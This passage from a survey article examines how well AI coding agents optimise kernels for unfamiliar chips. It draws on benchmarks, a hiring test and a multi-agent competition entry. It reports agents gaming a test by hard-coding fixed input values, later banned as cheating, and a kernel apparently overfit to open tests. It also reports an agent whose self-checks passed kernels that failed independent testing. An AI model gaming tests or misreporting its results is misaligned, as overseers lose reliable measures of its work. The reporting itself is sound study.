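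*Hawkeye* describes another way to supply what a manual leaves out. For each new GPU generation, an expert writes ten small test programs, one for each common optimisation strategy, which can be reused across many kernels and number formats. With these programs, coding agents wrote code that approached and sometimes beat expert-written PyTorch or Triton code on three generations of NVIDIA GPU and on AMD's MI350. Writing ten short programs is much less work than hand-writing a kernel for every operation, but someone still has to understand the new chip well enough to write them.

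### A machine that Anthropic made up

A real chip may have left some trace in a model's training data, but Tristan Hume, an engineer at Anthropic, invented a chip for a hiring test. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test in detail. The chip exists only as a simulator written in Python. It has vector instructions and, like a GPU, a scratchpad memory that the program must manage itself. It can also run several units in the same cycle, but only if the programmer packs their instructions together. For example, if five units are free, five independent operations take one cycle when packed together, instead of five cycles when run one at a time.

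The task is to speed up a program that follows many paths through a tree at once, starting from code that does everything one step at a time. Candidates can watch a trace of every instruction, and they may use AI. More than 1,000 people have taken the test. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the original four-hour limit, so Hume made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours. Then Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result in that time. The scores, in cycles (fewer is better), were:

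| System | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours in a test harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | an ordinary Claude Code session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | much longer than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The best human solution, written with no time limit, was substantially faster than any of these. Hume's list ends with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

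Opus 4.5 needed a hint along the way. In the first session that Hume watched, it passed the hiring threshold in under an hour and then stopped, having concluded that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. Most human candidates conclude the same. Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, and after some thought it found a trick that got around the bottleneck. It had learned the machine well enough to find the trick, but not to know that there was one to look for. (The later runs in the harness did keep improving with more time.)

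Hume then tried to design a test that Claude would fail. The first attempt required rearranging a table of data without several reads colliding in the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 solved that too once it had more time to think. Hume thinks this is because engineers have struggled with the problem on many kinds of chip, so the model had plenty of experience to draw on.

The second attempt borrowed from programming games by the studio Zachtronics, which have tiny, awkward instruction sets. In one game, a chip holds about ten instructions and has one or two registers, so a player may have to use the program's current position as memory. Hume wrote similar puzzles, in which the aim is to use as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first one, and Hume's colleagues could still outperform it on a larger set.

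This is some evidence, though not very strong, that the model can program only machines like the ones it knows. The puzzles differ from the earlier test in several ways. They reward short programs rather than fast ones, and they come without a trace or any other debugging tool. Hume was also looking for something Claude could not do, and would have kept looking if the puzzles had been easy for it. The result does show that a complete and very short description of a machine is not always enough, because the whole instruction set is tiny and a missing fact about the hardware cannot explain the failure.

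### Does the new chip have to resemble an old one?

The results on RISC-V fit the idea that models rely on what they already know. Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on BOOM, an ordinary RISC-V processor, and it solved all ten tasks. When they took away the instruction manual for two of the tasks, it still solved both, evidently because it already knew RISC-V. On PLENA, by contrast, models sometimes used instructions that do not exist, presumably by analogy with other chips.

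Resemblance can't fully explain the results, though. On the ten single operations tested on all three accelerators, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts on PLENA, which has the unusual instruction set, compared with 27 on the RISC-V-based Coral chip and 16 on AMD's. The researchers also tested the same operations in the native instructions of NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA does not publicly document these instructions, so the researchers had to assemble a short guide with an open-source tool, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts. Models know a great deal about NVIDIA GPUs in general, but that did not make up for the poor guide.

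Across the three accelerators, success rose with the length of the instruction documentation, which was about 9,800 tokens for PLENA, 3,700 for Coral and 2,800 for AMD's chip. The ranking alone would be weak evidence that fuller documentation helps, because the chips differ in other ways. PLENA has single instructions for operations such as exponentials, and the checks allowed small rounding errors on PLENA but required exact answers on Coral. But the experiments with thinner manuals also suggest that fuller documentation helps.

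*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, varies the hardware more carefully by following Arm processors through several generations of added instructions. Neon, the oldest set, works on short rows of numbers, and the later SVE and SVE2 extend the same idea to rows of different lengths. SME2 is a bigger change because it adds up products in a two-dimensional tile, and the program has to switch the processor into a special mode first. Agents had 40 tool calls to compile, run or inspect their code, and *KernelShift* compared the speed of the result with that of expert kernels.

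Moving from SVE to SVE2 made almost no difference to the four models tested, but moving to SME2 changed the results for some of them. On six kinds of kernel tuned by Arm's experts, GLM-5.3 fell from 0.46 times the experts' speed to 0.21, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 0.21 to 0.09. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.44 to 0.56, with large differences between runs. The models diverged because some used SME2's new tiles much more than others. Opus 4.8 used them in 15 of its 18 final kernels, GLM-5.3 in 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1. On one matrix multiplication, Opus 4.8 reached 0.94 times the experts' speed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used the older style of instruction, reached 0.05.

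AI models do tend to write code for older chips, but the strongest model in this comparison mostly avoided this. The tendency can make a better chip look worse, as it did with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-luna. On an Apple M4, GPT-5.6-luna reached 0.141 times the experts' speed when it could use only Neon instructions, but 0.085 times when it could also use SME2, because the model lost time on new code that was slow or did not work.

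When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-luna Arm's documentation, its score on SME2 rose from 0.083 to 0.130, and it made about half as many compilation errors. However, its best versions used the older Neon instructions instead of SME2 for 14 of the 20 kernels, up from 7 without the documentation. A list of common SME2 mistakes, with examples, helped more and doubled the score to 0.167, although 5 of the 20 kernels got slower. The documentation did not help on SVE, which the models already handled well.

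In nearly all these experiments the agents could also run their code, so the results do not show how well they would do with a manual alone. Zang and colleagues came closest to testing this. In one part of their study, Opus 4.6 had to write each Triton kernel in one attempt, from a description of the operation and the platform's constraints. It got 37 to 46 per cent right, depending on the platform, and did no worse overall on the less familiar chips than on NVIDIA's. The same model got 83 to 96 per cent right when it worked as an agent that could run and correct its kernels.

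## Whether trial and measurement can replace prior knowledge

Trial clearly helped Opus 4.6 to write Triton kernels, but it is less clear how far trial can replace knowledge that a system lacks. Experiments from 2026 support two views. One is that trial on the chip can supply most of what training left out, so a system needs little more than extra time to handle an unfamiliar chip. The other is that a system can make good use only of results that resemble what it already knows, so more attempts will not make up for the missing knowledge.

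### Twelve days on an unfamiliar chip

The South Korean company FuriosaAI makes an accelerator called RNGD. Programmers write kernels for it in furiosa-opt, a recent language based on Rust that has little documentation. In September 2026, teams competed to speed up three kernels from Google's language model Gemma-4-12B on this chip. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) describes an entry for which AI agents wrote all the code, some running Claude Opus 5.5 and others GPT-6 Astra. Chun assumes, without testing it, that both models' training data contained little about the chip or its language.

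Before optimising anything, the agents built up a set of notes from three sources:

- **The manual.** They wrote a summary with 716 citations and checked each one against the text. In 683 cases the manual fully supported the claim. It contradicted none of the others, and the agents corrected those 33.
- **Microbenchmarks.** RNGD has two halves, called clusters. A program that only loaded weights from memory ran 1.47 times as fast on both clusters as on one, so the two must share something that limits them. If one cluster needs 100 microseconds for a load, both together need 68, where someone with only a block diagram might expect 50.
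- **Failures.** When the compiler rejected a program or the chip behaved unexpectedly, the agents wrote a rule about which code is legal. Where the compiler had refused something, the rule quoted the exact error message, so that an agent with the same error could find it.

Partway through, the organisers released a new version of the compiler and changed how they graded entries. Some of the notes might now be wrong, so the agents rechecked them. A tool put each forbidden piece of code back into their kernels and recompiled them to see whether the same error appeared. Of 141 rules, the agents confirmed 78, rewrote 16 and dropped 2. They kept the other 45, having found nothing on the new version that confirmed or contradicted them.

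Up to 36 agents then worked at once, some on new designs and others on single changes to the best kernel so far. They shared the chips with the other teams and could run only two jobs at a time, each lasting at most 70 seconds. In 283 hours they could run at most about 29,000 full-length jobs. To save jobs, before running a new design an agent had to compile it and show, from speeds already measured, that it should gain at least 3 per cent.

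The final kernels were on average (by geometric mean) 9.293 times as fast as the official starting versions:

| Kernel | Starting cycles | Final cycles | Speedup | Final time ÷ estimated floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention inputs | 250,514 | 66,817 | 3.75 | 1.22 |
| Attention output | 404,633 | 36,227 | 11.17 | 1.25 |
| Feed-forward block | 3,703,473 | 193,246 | 19.16 | 1.11 |

The last column is more informative than the speedups, which depend on how slow the starting versions were. The floor is the time needed just to move a kernel's weights from memory. The agents measured this time on the chip with programs that only moved weights, except for the first kernel, whose floor they calculated from the measured transfer rate. Chun calls the floor a planning reference rather than a proven bound. The entry came 7th of 79 on the public leaderboard, so six teams found faster kernels.

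A change to the feed-forward kernel shows how the agents used measurement. One agent rearranged the work so that the two clusters no longer exchanged intermediate results. The first version moved only 390 to 450 bytes per cycle, against 554 for the existing kernel, because it fetched the weights in small pieces. The agent rebuilt it to fetch larger pieces, raising the rate to between 519 and 533. That was still below the old rate, but the kernel no longer waited for the exchange, and its time fell from 241,250 cycles to 234,468.

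Calculation from the compiler's own information worked much less well. The compiler produces a schedule with the number of cycles it expects a kernel to take, and the agents at first used this to rank their designs. The schedule predicted gains of between 6.7 and 14 per cent for four versions of the first kernel, but they gained at most 2.7 per cent on the chip. Eighteen changes that the agents accepted took between 1.75 and 2.38 times as long as planned. Because this ratio varied, the schedule could put designs in the wrong order. For example, a kernel planned at 100 cycles might take 238, while one planned at 110 might take 193. The schedule did reflect large structural changes, so the agents still used it to filter designs, but they made the final choice by measuring on the chip.

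Measurements on the chip were also noisy. Before the grading changed, repeated measurements of the same program could differ by as much as 12.6 per cent. Late in the run the agents therefore compared each candidate with the best kernel up to 11 times before accepting it. Chun estimates that even this test would pass a worthless change 7 to 9 per cent of the time.

A search can also raise its score by exploiting the test rather than by making better use of the chip. The competition first used one fixed set of inputs, and the agents proposed shortcuts that relied on it. One kernel hard-coded the number 137 because the test always placed its token at position 137. Chun accepted these shortcuts at first, to see how far they could raise the score, and later banned them as cheating. Chun judged that the organisers' new inputs would have broken 6 of the 10 shortcuts. The final kernels contain none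 of them, and Chun excluded from the results all 44 leaderboard entries that used them.

This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can get close to a chip's limit without having known the chip beforehand. It does not show that measurement was responsible, because the agents also had a manual, a research paper on the chip's design, working kernels to start from and a compiler with error messages. Chun ran no ablations (repeat runs with one part of the system removed), not even one without the agents' notes, so we cannot tell how much the notes added or which of the three sources mattered most.

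### Weights that stay frozen

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's performance as an optimiser depends more on what it learned in training than on the feedback it gets. The paper contrasts language models with older search methods, although both propose a candidate, test it and use the result to choose the next one.

An older method keeps a search state θ, which it updates after every test by a rule U:

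xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), then θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

A language model has weights θ that never change during the search. New results go into its context c, the text it reads before each proposal:

xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), then cₖ₊₁ = cₖ with the new candidate and result added

The older method starts with no information about the task and fits itself to the results. The language model can make good guesses from the start, but Redko and colleagues argue that it cannot change how it interprets feedback. If its training suits the task badly, it will keep misinterpreting the results.

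The first test of this used mathematical functions that the models could not see. A model proposed a point, received the function's value there, and had 50 attempts to find the lowest value. The models competed against CMA-ES, a standard method that keeps a cloud of promising points, which it moves and reshapes as results come in. On random functions with many low points, the three language models won 82 of 100 contests on average. They won only 40 of 100 on problems based on physical systems, and 13 of 48 on a standard set with five variables. They tended to stay near the best point found so far, even when prompted to imitate Bayesian optimisation, a method that also accounts for uncertainty about untried points.

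The experiment on kernels compared CUDA with TVM IR, the form in which the TVM compiler represents programs. TVM IR is much rarer in public code, and two of the models were measurably less certain of each next word when writing it. Each model had up to five attempts per kernel. After each, a second prompt either diagnosed the failure or, if the kernel worked, suggested a further optimisation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of the three models, the share of correct kernels changed as follows from the first attempt to the fifth:

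| Problems | CUDA | TVM IR |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sizes, single operations | 62% → 66% | 60% → 50% |
| Usual sizes, combinations | 43% → 73% | 44% → 35% |
| Small sizes, single operations | 47% → 59% | 78% → 67% |
| Small sizes, combinations | 35% → 56% | 77% → 49% |

The other two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, showed the same pattern except for a fall from 55 to 54 per cent in CUDA.

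These figures are weaker evidence against trial and measurement than they seem. A failed fifth attempt does no harm if the system keeps its best earlier kernel, and by that measure the models improved on their first attempts more often in TVM IR than in CUDA. The tasks also differed. In CUDA the model had to translate a PyTorch program, whereas in TVM IR it received a correct but slow program, which further optimisation could easily break. Redko and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this difference, they cannot attribute the results to unfamiliarity alone. At small sizes, between 35 and 57 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's TVM IR kernels outperformed PyTorch's own compiler, compared with at most 2 per cent of its CUDA kernels.

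The comparison with MetaSchedule, TVM's automatic search, is harder to dismiss. MetaSchedule changes a program at random, uses a statistical model to pick the most promising versions, times them and refits the model to the results. It performed about as well as the language models at the usual sizes. At unusually small sizes, such as a matrix multiplication with each dimension cut to a sixteenth, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the language model.

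Redko and colleagues suspect that the language models kept using settings suited to larger problems. In a separate test, two of the models wrote CUDA kernels for ten input sizes, and for matrix multiplication three values of the main settings covered up to 78 per cent of the kernels. Such fixed choices made a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than the best ones. This shows a strong habit, but the models received no timings in that test, so feedback might have changed it. MetaSchedule may also have had more feedback, because it ran with its default settings and times a batch of versions in each round, while a language model had five attempts. As with ATLAS, people had also built a great deal of knowledge into the set of programs it searches.

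The argument from frozen weights also has a gap, because the update rule U in an older method is just as fixed as a language model's weights. Only the stored data that the rule works on changes, and a language model's context is also stored data. A fixed program can learn if it turns a longer record into better proposals. Only experiments can settle whether a particular model does this.

### Keeping a memory of past attempts

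In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write kernels for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Programmers write these kernels in Ascend C, which has very little public code. With four tries and a few examples, GPT-5.2 solved 92 per cent of single-operation tasks in CUDA but only 14 per cent in Ascend C. On tasks that combine operations, it solved 90 per cent in CUDA and 2 per cent in Ascend C. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns and do not really learn to program new hardware.

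Their own system, EvoKernel, suggests otherwise. It leaves GPT-5.2's weights alone and gives it a memory of earlier attempts at all the problems, including failures. Before each new attempt, the system looks up entries that resemble the current problem and shows the model those that have proved most useful. It scores the usefulness Q of an entry by a simple rule:

new Q = Q + α × (r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the attempt that used the entry produced a correct kernel and −1 otherwise, and α sets how fast the score changes. With α at 0.2, an entry that starts at 0 rises to 0.2 after one success and 0.36 after two, then drops to about 0.09 after a failure. Once a problem has a correct kernel, the system uses a second score that rewards speed. The scores are a search state in Redko and colleagues' sense, since they change with every result, even though the model that reads the entries stays frozen.

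With 30 attempts at each of 200 problems, GPT-5.2 solved:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 11% |
| Repairing its own attempts at the same problem | 22% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 46% |
| EvoKernel's shared memory | 83% |

The model had solved 4 per cent on its first attempt with EvoKernel. All the methods had the same number of attempts per problem, but the shared memory pools the results of up to 6,000 attempts, while the other methods start afresh on every problem. The gain seems to come from that pooling. When the model worked through the single operations first and kept the memory, it solved 64 per cent of the combinations within 17 rounds, compared with 34 per cent without that memory.

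EvoKernel also started with some prior knowledge, because its memory began with templates for Ascend C's functions. Its best kernel for a problem was typically 3.6 times as fast as its first correct one, but many remained slower than the Ascend version of PyTorch. On a separate set of 70 attention kernels, EvoKernel got 79 per cent right on Ascend, compared with 97 per cent in CUDA. Of the correct kernels, 22 per cent beat the baseline on Ascend, compared with 72 per cent in CUDA.

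### From correct kernels to fast ones

In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same lag on NVIDIA's GPUs, which models know well. They ran GEAK, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, for three rounds on 176 problems. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2 to 30.7 per cent, but the average speed of the correct kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times PyTorch's.

Part of this fall comes from averaging. Repair added kernels that had been failing, and these were slow. Those that GEAK fixed in the first round of repairs averaged only 1.16 times PyTorch's speed. More importantly, the kernels that were already correct still averaged 1.58 times PyTorch's speed after that round. The agent had three rounds to speed them up, but very few of its 352 revisions were aimed at speed. 102 changed nothing of substance, and 101 corrected the masks that keep a program from reading past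 the end of its data.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback the agent received. An error message or a wrong output points to a fault that a small edit can repair. A slow running time does not show which part of the code is slow, and the remedy may be a different tile size or a new data layout. One kernel failed to compile in the first round, gave wrong answers in the second, and was correct in the third but ran at 0.076 times PyTorch's speed. To find each value, it recalculated the position in every input array from scratch. Wang and colleagues also predict that further rounds will not reverse the decline, but three rounds with one model are weak evidence for that.

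In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) obtained very different results with stronger models and more time. They gave Claude Code a short instruction to write a kernel for an NVIDIA B200 that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one. The agent could time the existing kernel but not read its code. It received no notes on the hardware, no testing program and no plan. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the main model, its kernels were on average 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as the best open-source library on 8 of 10 operations. On the forward pass of attention, which people have worked hardest to optimise, its kernel reached only 0.77 times the library's speed.

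One run on a form of linear attention lasted 8.9 hours. The existing kernel took 125.1 microseconds.

1. The agent began in Triton at 302 microseconds and estimated that it could not get below about 146 that way.
2. It timed the B200's matrix instructions with microbenchmarks and switched to CUDA. After 1.3 hours it had reached 165 microseconds, and later 153.8.
3. At 4.2 hours it judged that the scratchpad's bandwidth was holding this design back, and moved the main calculation to a newer kind of matrix instruction. It wrote small test kernels to check how the chip expects the data to be laid out.
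4. The first version with the new instruction took 235 microseconds, much worse than before. The agent kept at it, passed the existing kernel after 6.2 hours and finished at about 96 microseconds.

An optimiser that always stays close to its best result, as Redko and colleagues' models did, would have abandoned the new design at 235 microseconds. The agent in this example used measurement to improve speed, which GEAK rarely did.

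JustGoal does not show that an agent can do without prior knowledge. The B200 is a recent member of a family of chips with an enormous amount of public code, and Fable 5.1 could draw on its training. The agent had no notes in its prompt, but that is a much smaller handicap on a B200 than on RNGD. The agent's own checks were also fallible, since only 22 of the 26 kernels that it had checked and released for seven of the operations passed an independent test.

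### Notes that the chip has confirmed

ForgeKernel, a later system by mostly the same team, keeps notes, as Chun's agents do. When it discovers something about the hardware, it writes a separate small program to test the finding on the chip, and stores the finding only if the test confirms it. Each entry describes what the hardware does, when this applies and how to recognise it, and includes a short working example. Agents consult the notes when working on later kernels.

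Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeKernel*, are among the few to have measured what such notes add. They optimised three kernels with the notes and again without them, on NVIDIA's H100, and compared the results with expert versions:

| Kernel | With notes | Without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, backward pass | 0.6% faster | 0.3% faster |
| Linear attention | 1.5% slower | 16.4% slower |
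| Sparse attention | 2.0% faster | 6.2% faster (on different inputs) |

The notes made a large difference to one kernel and hardly any to another, and the third comparison is unreliable because the inputs differed. Each figure comes from a single run. When the team removed a different aid, a listing of the existing kernel's machine code, the linear-attention kernel was 16.2 per cent faster than the expert version. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one that seems to come from the notes.

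ForgeKernel also worked on Huawei's Ascend 910C. On a public benchmark of 53 operations, it passed all 1,060 open tests and 4,185 of 4,240 hidden ones, and its kernels ran at 1.84 times the baseline speed overall. A few months earlier, GPT-5.2 had struggled to write any correct kernel for Ascend without help. The two studies used different tests, so their results are not directly comparable, but ForgeKernel's results are strong evidence that language models can program this kind of chip.

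The average includes some weak results. One sparse-attention kernel ran at 1.46 times the baseline speed on the open tests but only 0.21 times on the hidden ones, so the search may have fitted it to the open tests. A speedup can also be high because the reference is easy to beat. *ForgeSystem* (2026) reports that a related system needed 12 to 20 rounds to beat its reference on an H100 but only 3 to 5 on Ascend. The most likely reason is that people have put far less effort into the Ascend references.

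### Why the results disagree

The studies used very different models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model Redko and colleagues used, was far behind Claude Opus 4.8 on Arm's new instructions in *KernelShift*. Opus 4.8 was itself the weakest of the three models that Chen and colleagues tried with the JustGoal instruction. On 12 tasks, each with a 24-hour limit, it averaged 0.51 times the speed of the existing kernels, compared with 0.67 times for Opus 5 and 1.18 times for Fable 5.1. All three had the same instruction and time limit, so the difference must come mainly from the model.

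A stronger model might know more about the chip, or it might learn more from each result. EvoKernel offers a clue as to which matters. On their first attempts at Ascend C with the memory system, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 3 per cent of the problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 1 per cent and GPT-5.2 solved 4 per cent. After 30 attempts the figures were 5.5, 9.5 and 83 per cent. The three began almost level, so GPT-5.2's advantage seems to lie mostly in its use of experience. (A first attempt is a crude test of knowledge, and GPT-5.2 may have known useful things that were not enough for a correct kernel.)

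Limits on testing varied just as much, from three rounds for GEAK and five attempts for Redko and colleagues' models to 12 days for Chun's agents. The linear-attention run above would have counted as a failure if it had stopped after five hours. But more attempts help little if the model cannot use them. The two weaker models in EvoKernel were still below 10 per cent after 30 attempts with a shared memory.

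Even strong models benefit from tools. When Chen and colleagues added one sentence telling Fable 5.1 to use NVIDIA's profiler, which shows where a kernel spends its time, its results rose from 1.08 to 1.28 times the existing kernel's speed on one task, from 0.90 to 1.17 times on another, and from 1.32 to 1.65 times on a third. Each result comes from one run, but all three improved. A profiler supplies the information that Wang and colleagues found missing from timing alone. In EvoKernel's tests, Codex solved twice as many problems as simple repair with the same model and number of attempts, probably because it could use a command line and inspect files.

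Notes seem to help most where the model has the least prior knowledge. On NVIDIA's chips, ForgeKernel's notes had mixed effects, and a link to a library of expert advice did not consistently improve JustGoal's results. On Ascend, the shared memory nearly quadrupled the number of problems that GPT-5.2 solved, compared with repair alone. In the clearest case, Zheng and colleagues gave a weaker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the memory that GPT-5.2 had built up, with everything about the test problems removed. DeepSeek's score on 50 new problems rose from 6 to 58 per cent. It could not have gathered these notes itself, so for a weak model, knowledge from another model's trials can replace prior knowledge even where its own trials cannot.

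Based on these comparisons, I would rank the strength of the model as the most important factor and, on unfamiliar chips, notes as the second. The evidence comes from separate studies with different chips, tasks and measures of success, and no one has yet varied all the factors being ranked on one chip.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The chip for such an experiment should be one that no model can have seen. A simulated machine like the one in Hume's hiring test would do, with new instruction names and with delays, core counts and memory sizes chosen at random. The experimenters would then vary four things:

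| Factor | Less | More |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | names and syntax of the instructions | full manual |
| Measurement | compiler errors and whether the answers are right | also timings, a profiler and freedom to run microbenchmarks |
| Notes | erased after each kernel | kept for later kernels |
| Model | an older one | a current one |

This makes 16 combinations. Running each five times, to average out luck, would make 80 runs. At JustGoal's limit of 24 hours a run, they would take 80 days on one machine or eight on ten. Every run would need the same allowance of tokens and machine time. The test inputs would have to change and stay hidden, or the agents might find shortcuts like those in the RNGD competition.

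A curve for each combination would show how close the best correct kernel had come to the machine's limit after each hour. If runs with the full manual started well ahead but runs with only the syntax caught up after ten hours, measurement would have replaced the manual in that time. If the curves levelled off at different heights, measurement would not have replaced it within the time allowed. Comparing the two models would show whether the gap narrows as models improve.

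An experiment could test Redko and colleagues' claim about familiarity by giving the same machine two programming languages, one that looks like CUDA and one with an invented syntax. Every task would have the same starting program and the same goal, which would remove the difference between Redko and colleagues' CUDA and TVM IR tasks. Comparing the agent with an ordinary autotuner that is allowed the same number of timings would show how much the agent gains from interpreting its results, beyond keeping the fastest version.

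A smaller version is possible on RNGD itself. Chun has published the agents' prompts, the profiler and the acceptance test. Another team with access to the chip could run the same agents with an empty set of notes, then with only the summary of the manual, and then with only the microbenchmarks.

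## Whether a system can tell that it has reached the peak

Ideally, an agent optimising a kernel stops when no faster kernel exists. In Hume's hiring test, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped because it wrongly believed that memory bandwidth ruled out further progress. Avoiding this mistake requires recognising the peak, and neither people nor AI systems have a general way to do that.

### Why no general method exists

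No optimiser can take any program and return the fastest program that always gives the same answers. If one existed, someone could use it to find out whether any given program P ever stops, which no program can do for every P. They would write a second program, Q, that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and answers 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. If P never stops, Q always answers 0, so the optimiser would return a program that immediately answers 0. If P does stop, Q answers 1 for every large enough n, so the optimiser would return a different program.

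Some functions have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with what is now called the speedup theorem. For any computable amount of speedup, such as cutting the running time to its square root, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that is at least that much faster on all but finitely many inputs. With the square-root speedup, if one program takes a trillion steps on a large enough input, another takes at most a million, a third at most a thousand, and so on. The programs get longer as they get faster, and no procedure can generate the whole sequence, as Marcus Hutter notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*.

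Neither result has much bearing on a particular kernel. Blum constructed his function for the proof, and its speedups appear only as the inputs grow without limit. Ignoring variation between runs, a kernel that multiplies two matrices of fixed size on one chip takes a whole number of clock cycles, so some correct kernel must take the fewest. Someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every program that fits in the chip's memory, but there are far too many to try in practice.

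### Searching through proofs

Hutter also describes an algorithm that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. It does three things side by side:

- With a tenth of its time, it lists proofs, looking for any which show that some program solves the problem and stays within some time limit.
- With another tenth, it works out these time limits for the input at hand and notes which program has the lowest.
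- With the rest, it runs that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever it finds a better one.

Suppose a program has a provable time limit t(x) on input x. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the running time of Hutter's algorithm as roughly:

5 × t(x) + d × (time to work out t(x)) + c

The factor of 5 comes from the third task. Starting again with doubled allowances takes at most 4 times t(x), and because the task gets only 80 per cent of the time, that limit rises to 5 times t(x).

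The constants d and c do not depend on the input, but they are enormous. The time needed to find a proof roughly doubles with each bit of its length, so a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Even without these constants, a factor of 5 is too loose for kernels. The invented language model from the first section needs at least 3 ms a token, and this guarantee would allow 15 ms. The algorithm can also never confirm that it has found the fastest program, because a later proof could always lead to a faster one.

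### Trying every short program

For very short programs, a search can prove that it has found the best version. In 1987 Massalin described a *superoptimiser* for the Motorola 68000 processor, which tried every sequence of one instruction from a chosen list, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gave the right answers. One of its results computes the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions without any jumps. The first instruction doubles the number, which moves its sign bit into a flag, and the other three compute the answer from that flag and a check for zero.

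The search tries shorter sequences first, so the first correct one it finds is the shortest. One wrong answer rules out a candidate, so only the winner needs a proof that it is right for every input. Such a proof is feasible for short code without loops, because a 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion possible values. But the shortest sequence may not be the fastest, and proving which is fastest would also require exact timings for every sequence on the chip.

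The number of candidates grows very quickly with length. With 100 possible instructions at each position, there are 100 million sequences of four instructions but 10²⁴ sequences of twelve, which would take about 30 million years to check at a billion a second. Real tools skip many of these, but that only lets them search sequences a few instructions longer. STOKE, a superoptimiser that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken described in 2013, makes random changes to a program instead of trying every sequence, and mostly keeps those that make it faster or more nearly correct. On one routine from the OpenSSL encryption library, it found code 1.6 times as fast as a standard compiler's. It could prove that the new code gave the same answers, but not that it was the fastest possible.

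An exhaustive search of a few settings is even weaker evidence that a system has reached the peak. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports testing all 12 tile configurations on each of nine kernels written by a language model. For seven of them, the model's original choice was the best or within 2 per cent of it. Yet none of the kernels that were slower than the baseline overtook it, because the problem was in the kernels themselves rather than their tile sizes.

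Modern kernels are much too long for Massalin's method. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Amazon whose finished kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. They looked for software that could at least prove the kernels correct, but found none that models how NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run their newest instructions. The best candidate covered about 16 per cent of their problems, so they tested the kernels instead.

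### Calculating a limit

Nobody can rule out every faster kernel one at a time, so engineers calculate a time that no kernel can beat. NVIDIA calls this the *speed-of-light* bound, and it is the roofline bound applied to a whole computation. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that derives this bound from a program's source code. A language model first rewrites the program as simple loops. The tool runs both versions and compares their outputs to catch mistakes, and then ordinary code counts the operations and the bytes.

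In one of their examples, a program multiplies some data by one matrix and the result by another, which takes 83.9 million operations. If two kernels do this on an H100, the first writes its result to main memory and the second reads it back. Together they move 2.03 MB, and the lower bound on the running time is 1.00 microseconds. A single kernel can keep the intermediate result on the chip, so it moves only 0.99 MB and the bound falls to 0.82 microseconds. An optimiser that had only the first bound would classify 1.00 microseconds as the best possible time, although a single kernel might take 18 per cent less.

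The order of the steps also affects how much work a calculation takes. Multiplying three matrices of sizes 1,000 × 10, 10 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 10 from left to right takes 20 million individual multiplications. Starting with the last two takes only 200,000 and gives the same answer apart from rounding. For a chain of four matrices in one of DeepSeek's models, working from left to right needs 2.04 times as many operations as the best order. A bound calculated for one order applies only to programs that use that order. This is also how the system in *Xe-Forge* got some kernels above the roofline.

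A bound can also be so loose that no program reaches it. The simple bound assumes that each number comes from main memory only once, as if the cache were unlimited. Huang and colleagues compared it with a stricter bound that accounts for the real cache, using KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems from Stanford. On the 100 single-operation problems, PyTorch's ordinary kernels took on average 4.3 times as long as the simple bound, but only 1.9 times as long as the stricter one. A system that used the simple bound to decide when to stop would have kept looking for speedups that the cache made impossible.

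Language models are unreliable when they estimate these limits directly. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got the limit right for 83 per cent of 270 KernelBench problems, but for only 38 per cent of those that covered larger parts of a model. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were out by more than a factor of ten. SOLAR can also make mistakes, because a wrong translation may still match the original on the inputs it tests. It also uses only the matrices' sizes, so it misses savings that depend on their contents, such as repeated rows.

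### How close the best kernels come

SOL-ExecBench, the NVIDIA benchmark from the first section, scores kernels against these bounds. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models and run on the B200. The score depends on three times, the kernel's own, the bound and that of a baseline:

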